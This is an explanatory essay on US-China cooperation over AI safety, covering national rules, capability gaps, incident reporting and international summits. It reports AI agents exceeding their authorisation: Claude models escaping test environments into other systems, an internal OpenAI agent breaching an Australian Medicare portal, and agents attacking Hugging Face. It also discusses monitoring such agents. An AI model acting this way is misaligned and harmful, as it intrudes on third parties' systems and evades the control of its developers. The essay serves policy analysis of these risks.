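# International Cooperation on AI Safety and the Rivalry Between the United States and China

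## Who regulates advanced AI today, and what would cooperation consist of?

International cooperation on AI safety means any arrangement between countries that aims to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, from a contact point for emergencies to a binding limit that inspectors check. The United States and China matter most to it because their companies build the world's most advanced AI systems, and both governments regard the technology as critical to their contest for power. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an accelerating race between the two countries to build the most powerful systems. In 2026, the two governments also began official talks on the risks.

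Nearly all binding rules on AI are national or, in the European Union, regional. How much an agreement between countries could add depends on which systems and dangers those rules already cover.

### Frontier AI and three kinds of risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. The models that qualify change quickly, and a frontier model of early 2025 is ordinary by the end of 2026. Legislators need a more stable definition, so many use a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, describes South Korea's AI law, a framework from the Chinese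 standards committee TC260 and a draft bill in the US Congress as converging on roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The computation used to train a model is a rough guide to its ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it marks this figure as speculative. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capability scale with about a tenth of the computation. A rule that applies from 10²⁶ FLOP upward would have covered neither model.

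The dangers fall into three kinds, and they call for different things from governments.

Accidents and loss of control are unintended harms, in which a system malfunctions or acts in a way that its operators did not foresee and cannot easily stop. Small incidents have already occurred. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. How far such failures could grow is disputed. GCSP calls the unpredictable behaviour of highly autonomous systems the most debated danger on its list, but notes that national threat assessments include it.

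Misuse by criminals or other non-state groups is deliberate. For example, a gang might use a model to break into a hospital network, or a terrorist might use one to learn things about a pathogen that he could not have worked out alone. Whether the developer still controls access to the model matters a great deal in these cases.

Military use covers what armed forces and intelligence services deliberately do with AI, including against each other. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the American and Chinese agencies involved, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

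Accidents and terrorists threaten both states, so each gains if the other guards against them, whereas military use is a threat that each poses to the other. The same AI ability can create more than one of these threats, most obviously in cyber operations. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal, a defender or an intelligence agency. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which now assesses the cyber abilities of American models, has both offensive and defensive missions. Asia Society therefore expects cyber to be a sensitive subject for talks with Beijing, and suggests that biological, nuclear and similar weapons may be an easier place to start, because neither government wants third parties to acquire them.

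### How far Chinese models trail

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their main Chinese competitors include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The American companies are ahead, but the size of their lead depends on how it is measured.

In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. An open-weight model is one whose maker has published its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so that anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it. Epoch compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap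 for that day was the time between the two dates. This test is lenient towards open-weight models, because Epoch resampled the results many times and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher would have given a gap of six months.

Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public ones, and the closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The figure also compares open models with closed ones, so it reflects the gap between China and the United States only because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed. An older comparison by Epoch AI compares the two countries directly and finds that Chinese models have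 lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. At the time, no Chinese model had passed o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the May 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had passed it, with 152 points to o3's 147, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in the same week as Kimi K2.6, had 159.

The UK government has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in one dangerous ability, hacking. In July 2026 its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Both open models it tested were Chinese. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step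 attack against a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro kept up on the short tasks but fell further behind on the simulated attack.

AISI's result covers only cyber skills, and AISI warns against inferring other abilities from it. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. More important, the American models that GLM-5.2 matched all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded. AISI does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

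Later evaluations suggest that the gap in cyber capabilities has not closed further. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The Decoder reported that CAISI and AISI jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models at offensive tasks. In October, a short entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at 6 to 7 months.

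Stanford University's annual AI Index instead puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised as near parity. This need not contradict the other figures, because a few per cent on a test score can represent several months of work at the frontier. None of these figures includes unreleased models.

For policy, the lag in months, currently measured at around half a year, is probably the more useful number. AISI treats it as the time that defenders with access to the best closed models have to repair their systems before models with similar abilities can be downloaded. Once a model is available for download, its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards.

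### The rules in force in December 2026

#### United States

The federal approach is voluntary. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval before release. The order binds federal agencies, so a developer that ignores it breaks no rule and does not have to disclose anything.

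Outsiders cannot easily judge how the process works. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to publish the framework, which the government had kept confidential. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the process does not yet cover open-source models, which would be a large gap.

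On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for getting problems fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

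The US government has technical expertise. CAISI tests models under voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, and since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration has examined Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. Neither body can hold back a release based on what it finds. The government has used compulsory powers at least once, in an order under export regulations that, according to Asia Society, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5.

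Binding rules on safety come from the states. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of "critical safety incidents", which include theft of a model's parameters and harm from loss of control. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, about 72 hours according to GCSP, but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed SB 315.

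#### China

China has more binding AI regulation than the United States, and most of it concerns what the public sees. Sheehan calls it the most extensive and detailed in the world. It includes mandatory registration and testing of models, labels on AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots, and early rules for agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Regulators first aimed to keep AI from disrupting the state's control of information, and have since used the same tools for other purposes.

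The main enforcer of China's AI rules is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess its security and register with the regulator. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments. These rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. This is a serious limit for frontier safety because a system can do harm before its maker releases it.

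On catastrophic risk, China relies more on guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework lists misuse in the nuclear, biological and chemical fields, and TC260 has a separate tier for very advanced systems. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also worked with Concordia, a safety organisation, on a framework under which developers test for extreme risks before release. GCSP takes these documents, together with Western laws, as evidence that the major powers are converging. They show that people in both countries have similar worries, but a technical framework or a laboratory's own policy lacks the force of a statute, and a foreign government could not rely on it in the same way.

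#### European Union

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models specifically, although it builds few of them. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training content. Open-source models have some exemptions.

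The Act classifies the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

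The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts military systems, so it covers accidents and misuse but not the use of AI by armed forces.

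#### United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's AISI works with developers to test leading AI systems and find weaknesses that can be fixed before wide release. The UK government presents this work as building scientific capability inside the state, but developers' participation is voluntary. By the autumn of 2026, Parliament had passed no statute on frontier models, and no developer had a legal duty to give AISI access or disclose test results. Existing laws still apply to AI within the areas they cover. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, and Ofcom enforces online safety law.

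### Forms of cooperation

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing: the people who know how to test frontier models lack the power to decide anything, and the people with power lack the means to test. In the United States CAISI and the NSA hold different pieces, along with half a dozen other bodies. In China several ministries and the security services have a stake, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier risk. This matters for diplomacy, since each government needs a counterpart that understands the subject and can also commit the state. How much of a problem it is depends on what the two want to do together. The possible forms of cooperation, from least to most demanding, are these:

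1. Contact. Officials know whom to call, or meet at intervals. This obliges neither side to reveal or change anything. The first American-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, were of this sort, and the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 starts here too.

2. Exchange of information. Governments tell each other about accidents, emerging threats or the way their own rules work. Each has to decide what it can afford to disclose. They also need common terms, because a report of a "serious incident" is of little use if the two sides mean different things by it. GCSP proposes a shared definition and a deadline of about 72 hours.

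3. Shared test methods. Two countries measure a dangerous ability in the same way, so that a result from one is meaningful to the other. AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3. Between rivals it is harder, since knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it. Sheehan would share a technique where the gain in safety far outweighs the gain in capability, and gives as an illustration one that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

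4. Joint research. Scientists from both countries work on the same safety problem over months or years. They need access to each other's people, data and unfinished ideas, which is much more than a finished test requires.

5. Agreed limits. Governments promise not to do something, or to stop their companies from doing it. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons comes near to this. For companies a promise needs domestic law behind it, and the June order gives the US government no power to block a release. Washington could sign such a limit and then find that it had to ask OpenAI or Anthropic to respect it.

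6. Limits that are checked. Each side accepts the same restraint and also gives the other some means of confirming it, which could involve data centres, computing records or the models themselves. A government would be opening some of its most valuable secrets to its main competitor.

These forms of cooperation are ordered by how much they require of a government, but governments need not adopt them in that order. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons when the two countries had held only one round of talks on AI. The more demanding forms are also not always more useful. For example, a prompt warning about a stolen model could do more good than a vague limit that nobody can check.

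People who favour cooperation disagree about how far up this list to aim. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, and would focus on contact, information and some exchange about testing, with each country acting on safety for its own reasons. He admits this may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. Asia Society expects a mixture to emerge over at least one to two years, with channels between technical experts, political oversight and a few narrow measures on risks both governments already recognise. GCSP hopes for common thresholds and testing before release, which would require governments to align their rules as well as discuss them.

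## What can national regulation not do alone?

Cooperation with other governments takes effort and sometimes means giving up secrets, and a government can deal with many harms from AI almost entirely through its own laws. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes in Shenzhen or San Francisco. The damage is local, and local regulation and liability can deal with it. He thinks the same of biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and deepfakes in domestic politics. But a model that automates cyberattacks or makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers people in countries that had no say in how its developer tested it.

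Supporters of cooperation can point to five possible gaps in national regulation: harm that begins in one country and affects another, open-weight models that cross borders, pressure to weaken rules for fear of falling behind, regulators' ignorance of what foreign developers know, and duplicate testing across countries. A national legislature could close some of these gaps on its own.

### Harm that starts in one country and lands in another

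In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The Australian government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put together a timeline. The main events, in Australian Eastern Standard Time, were these:

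- 19 June, around 4 to 5 am: The agent tries to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and fails. It then gets into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieves both public and non-public files. In the United States it is still 18 June, the date given in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.
- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.
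- 10 September, 2.42 am: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency notices the email that day.
- 11 September, 2.12 pm: The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms that the flaw is real and, according to TechRadar, notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency.
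- About 19 September: The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public.

The direct harm was small. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the non-public material consisted of things like aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The delay was the more serious failure. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, about 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach and 29 afterwards. These two periods need different remedies because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed.

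Australian law could have shortened both. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (April 2026) still treated existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Those laws made hacking a crime but let OpenAI decide whether to tell anyone about this incident, as both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had been trying to come up with a standard to apply, which a statute could have provided. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days sooner.

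The earlier 54-day delay is a reason to require monitoring. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one misuses the internet. Kwon said this change let the company alert the New South Wales state government to another hack within 48 hours. Australia could make such monitoring compulsory. It could also address its own part in the delay by naming an official to receive these reports and finding out why government systems failed to detect the intruder.

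American law has more direct authority over OpenAI, but no federal rule generally requires companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, although members of Congress have introduced a bill. California's SB 53 does require reports of critical safety incidents, but a breach that did so little harm probably would not have qualified, and the report would have gone to a state emergency office rather than to the Australian government. A federal duty to monitor internal agents would have done more, protecting foreign websites as well as American ones, even in countries with no AI law. But Congress answers to American voters, who have less reason to care about a portal in Australia.

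A cross-border duty to notify would require the United States to warn another country when an American system causes an incident there. Such a duty would probably have changed nothing in the summer of 2026, because no American law ensured that the US government would learn of the breach. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, sees the same obstacle to an incident channel between the United States and China. He told VOA, the American international broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own large AI developers disclose serious incidents to it. The two could then set a threshold above which one side alerts the other.

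The choice of threshold would determine whether incidents like the Medicare breach are covered. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would cover the breach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, and the breach would fall well short of that.

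An American reporting law with a low threshold could have allowed the Australian government to learn of the breach in August. An Australian law that OpenAI obeyed would have had the same result with one fewer step. For this kind of harm, then, a country needs another government's help mainly when it has no power over the developer.

### Open-weight models that cross borders

Reporting laws are much less useful for open-weight models. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in records of its own runs, but the maker of a downloaded model has no records of what people do with it on their own computers.

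A country can forbid its banks and hospitals to use an AI model that a foreign developer has released for anyone to download, and it can prosecute people on its territory who misuse the model. It cannot stop a criminal in another country from running a copy. The best opportunity to prevent such misuse comes before release, when usually only the developer's home government can require tests or safeguards. If that government does not act, the affected country cannot make up for it by improving its own laws.

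Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to take much action of this kind soon. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models, and Chinese developers release theirs openly to spread their technology at home and abroad. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) warn that China would see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. They suggest joint technical work on making the models more secure, which could help in principle, but they call this an unsolved problem.

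In the meantime, a country can defend itself by fixing its systems before open models catch up with the best closed ones. Some of the warnings it needs already come from abroad without any government's involvement. In October, Australia took several government websites offline and patched them after international security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

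However, access to the strongest models for this defensive work is uneven. Anthropic lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their systems through a programme called Project Glasswing. By July it included 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. A country outside the programme can't get this head start on repairs by passing a law unless it has something Anthropic or the US government wants.

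### Pressure to weaken rules

A government may hold back from strict rules because it fears that companies will invest elsewhere or that its own developers will fall behind. Australia has some reason to fear losing investment, because OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main customers of large data centres awaiting clearance there. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, an article on a news aggregator, suggests that threats to imprison executives could discourage companies from approving such projects. This is weak evidence, since it describes what companies might do. Strict rules may also strain relations with the United States, which had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes.

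So far this pressure has not stopped the Australian government, which announced on 10 November that it would legislate mandatory protections and create a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The pressure could still affect the details. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the announcement, notes that the government has published no draft bill, no start date and no thresholds for which companies or models the law will cover.

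A legislature can accept the economic cost of a strict rule, but the size of that cost depends partly on other countries. If the United States and the European Union impose the same duty as Australia, a company gains little by avoiding Australia. The fear of regulating alone is stronger between the United States and China, because each worries that slowing only its own developers will give the other the lead.

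MacCarthy and Schonander think neither country should make its safety measures conditional on the other's. Each should take precautions for its own reasons, as they believe both countries did when affirming human control over nuclear weapons. This advice makes sense when the country that takes a precaution also gets most of the protection. It is less convincing when much of the harm would fall abroad, as in the Medicare case, because a government that considers only its own interests will tend to do too little. Matching rules in other countries would make it easier for a government to do more, but no country can arrange them by itself.

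### What foreign developers know

Australia learned of the Medicare breach from the company responsible for it, and it also relies on developers to tell it whether there have been others. Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that, after OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. That may well be true, but the records belong to Anthropic, so members of parliament had to rely on the company's account.

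National law could reduce this dependence. In October the inquiry recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee also wants companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Such access would show officials more than incident reports can, because they wouldn't have to wait for something to go wrong. But the condition would affect only companies that want to train models in Australia, and experts could enter an office in San Francisco only if the company or the US government let them in.

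A developer's home government may have information that a foreign regulator cannot demand. Australia, for example, could see the NSA's classified findings on cyber capabilities, or the security assessments that Chinese companies give their regulator, only if the United States or China chose to share them. Both have reason to be careful, since a detailed account of how well a model attacks computer networks could help an attacker.

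Even the home government may not know about an AI agent that its developer uses only internally. Such an agent, like the one that entered the Medicare portal, could fall outside both the voluntary American tests and China's registration rules. Sharing information between governments is therefore most useful when at least one of them has already required its developers to disclose what they know.

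### Repeated testing

Castro warns that a major AI failure could lead third countries to impose tests that duplicate one another, which would slow both American and Chinese developers. He favours joint work on evaluation partly because it would reduce this duplication. Australia's planned law would add one more evaluator, its AI Safety Institute.

A government can avoid most duplicate testing without a treaty or common laws by accepting results from a foreign institute that it trusts, but it would need to see how the institute ran the tests. It may still want some repetition, because a second team can find a weakness that the first one missed, and a developer has less chance to tailor a model to several different tests than to one.

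The shortage of skilled evaluators is a better reason to cooperate. When Australia announced its plan, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the country would find people to carry it out. A country that cannot recruit enough evaluators could learn more from another institute's results than from a hurried test of its own. The savings in money and time would be modest compared with the benefit of learning about a danger that national law could not have revealed.

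### The case for relying on national law

The best argument against the need for cooperation is that frontier developers want customers, data centres and revenue in many countries, so governments can set conditions for them. The European Union already does this by applying its AI Act to foreign companies that enter its market.

Australia also plans to regulate through market access, and its proposal may also cover unreleased models. According to Piper Alderman, frontier companies that wish to operate in Australia would have to maintain security controls across all stages of development and deployment. OpenAI had not released the model behind the Medicare agent, so a law that covers only models on the market might have missed it. A law that binds the company, including its internal work, would be more likely to cover it.

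Companies may also accept such laws with little resistance. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. OpenAI gave New South Wales its 48-hour notice before Australia had passed such a law or signed any treaty on the subject. Public anger and a parliamentary inquiry seem to have been enough to make the companies cooperate, at least while the scandal was recent.

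Washington can affect the whole world through domestic action because a handful of American firms build the most capable models and much of the industry depends on chips from Nvidia, another American company. In June 2026, the government issued an export order barring foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model from the public altogether. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but continued to limit the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. If it used comparable powers to require monitoring and incident reports, it could cover most frontier models without negotiating with anyone.

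Finally, sceptics of diplomacy can use Triolo's point about domestic reporting. A government that agrees to share incident reports before it requires companies to file them has promised information it may never receive. Sceptics can argue that its time would be better spent passing the reporting law.

I find no good answer to this last point as a matter of sequence.

 Domestic reporting has to come before international reporting, and governments with large markets can do a great deal through their own conditions of access.

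The argument is weaker for less powerful countries. The June order showed what Washington could do to an American company, but it did so by shutting out foreign users, whose governments had no vote on it. Conditions on market access also do not bind a developer that does not want to do business in the country, and a company might leave a small market rather than comply. If an agent built by such a developer broke into a hospital network, the affected government would have to hope that the developer's home government knew about it and passed on a warning.

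National reporting laws can also conflict. Australia's review of the Medicare breach recommended protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. It also recommended that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. If American law required OpenAI to report a breach to Washington, and Washington forwarded the report to Canberra, the company might be supplying evidence for its own prosecution abroad. It would therefore have a reason to report as little as possible. The two governments would need to agree on how the recipient may use such a report. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the review mention Australia's work towards common global standards for incident reporting, so Canberra is already pursuing both a national law and an international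 approach.

### What other governments can add

Four additions survive the comparison with better national law:

- Warnings about developers that the affected country cannot bind. The home government has to collect the reports, and both governments need to agree on what to send and how the recipient may use it.
- Precautions before the release of an open-weight model, which the affected country can request but usually cannot impose.
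- Findings from classified or unpublished tests, especially for countries without the staff or access to run their own.
- A lower cost of strict rules, if other countries adopt similar ones and each government believes that the others will enforce them.

Warnings are probably the easiest to begin with, because a government can send one without restricting its developers or revealing how their models work. But a warning may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, so the recipient must be able to keep it secret and act on it quickly.

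## Have summits and the United Nations brought new actors into national governance?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four large summits on AI. In the same period the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, and in July 2026 China founded an international AI organisation. Many people who had played no part in regulating AI were able to present their views at these forums. That matters for national regulation only if governments then make changes at home, such as opening an office to test models, hiring people they would otherwise have overlooked, or passing a rule.

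By that standard, the summits were most successful at creating offices. They had less effect on how companies behave, and there is little evidence that they led to any binding law.

### Four summits, the UN and a Chinese organisation

| Forum | United States | China | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Attended; agreed to the declaration and to a separate statement on testing | Attended; agreed to the declaration only | An international scientific report; voluntary testing of models before release |
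| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Attended; signed the leaders' and the ministers' texts | Attended the ministers' session; signed neither text | A network of safety institutes; voluntary commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Attended; refused to sign | Attended; signed | No new duty; China launched CnAISDA alongside the summit |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Attended; signed | Attended; signed | Voluntary initiatives; no new duty |
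| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created August 2025 | Voted against the panel's membership | Voted for it | A panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting, with no power over states |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Had no part in founding it | Founder | A body based in Shanghai; no known duty for its members |

The summit at Bletchley Park in England produced two agreements with different members. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in warning that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Under the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they would gather shared evidence about the risks and write their own policies, which could differ by country, but no government had to take any specific action.

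The second day's agreement, on testing, was more practical. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies as participants. The list includes neither China nor any Chinese company. Testing started slowly. Four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute this access by late April 2024.

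The pattern grew stronger in Seoul, where the leaders who signed the main declaration came from the same ten countries and the European Union, as a comparison with the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows. Ministers from 27 countries signed a longer statement the next day. According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreements. The ministers hoped to prepare proposals before the Paris summit for defining when a model's risks become severe. Two years later, GCSP was still calling for common thresholds.

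The American position then changed. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by the international relations graduate Yaqi Li, reports that President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. Three weeks later, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement, which 61 countries and blocs supported. Washington and Beijing both signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it contained no concrete commitments, so the American signature is weak evidence that American policy had changed again.

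Washington has been more consistent about the United Nations. The General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise research for governments without telling them what to do. Governments are meant to discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight at the same meeting. In China Focus, Li calls this a reversal of the two countries' roles from two years earlier.

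China's organisation is the newest of these forums. President Xi Jinping promoted it at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in the autumn of 2025, and China established it during the World AI Conference in Shanghai the following July. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments published by a Stanford University project, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it as an attempt to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thinks China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not been especially successful. She finds this offer more attractive than most but won't be convinced until a broader range of countries joins.

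### Where the British and American institutes came from

The UK's AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, grew out of a taskforce that predates the summit. The government announced the taskforce in March 2023 to work on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and committed £100 million to it in April. The funding announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mostly about economic growth. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capabilities and planned to begin pilots in public services within six months. They also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but they did not mention a summit.

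The summit soon became part of the plan. When the government named the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair, he spoke of leading it "in the lead up to the first global summit on AI Safety" (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, according to a letter to the House of Lords from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The summit opened six days later. The taskforce had spent four months building a team to evaluate frontier models, and it became the institute on the summit's second day (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

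These dates show that Britain already had a funded state body for advanced AI before world leaders met at Bletchley, so the summit did not prompt the decision to build one. The body's purpose did change between April and November. It began as a taskforce meant to help Britain build and adopt AI. When it became an institute, its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances, chiefly by testing models built by others.

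The summit at least gave the government a deadline and an audience for this change, but it is hard to say how much of the change it caused, because the same ministers planned both during the same summer. In the foreword to the founding document, Donelan compares the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik. Such alarm could have led the government to hold a summit and to redirect the taskforce, without either decision causing the other.

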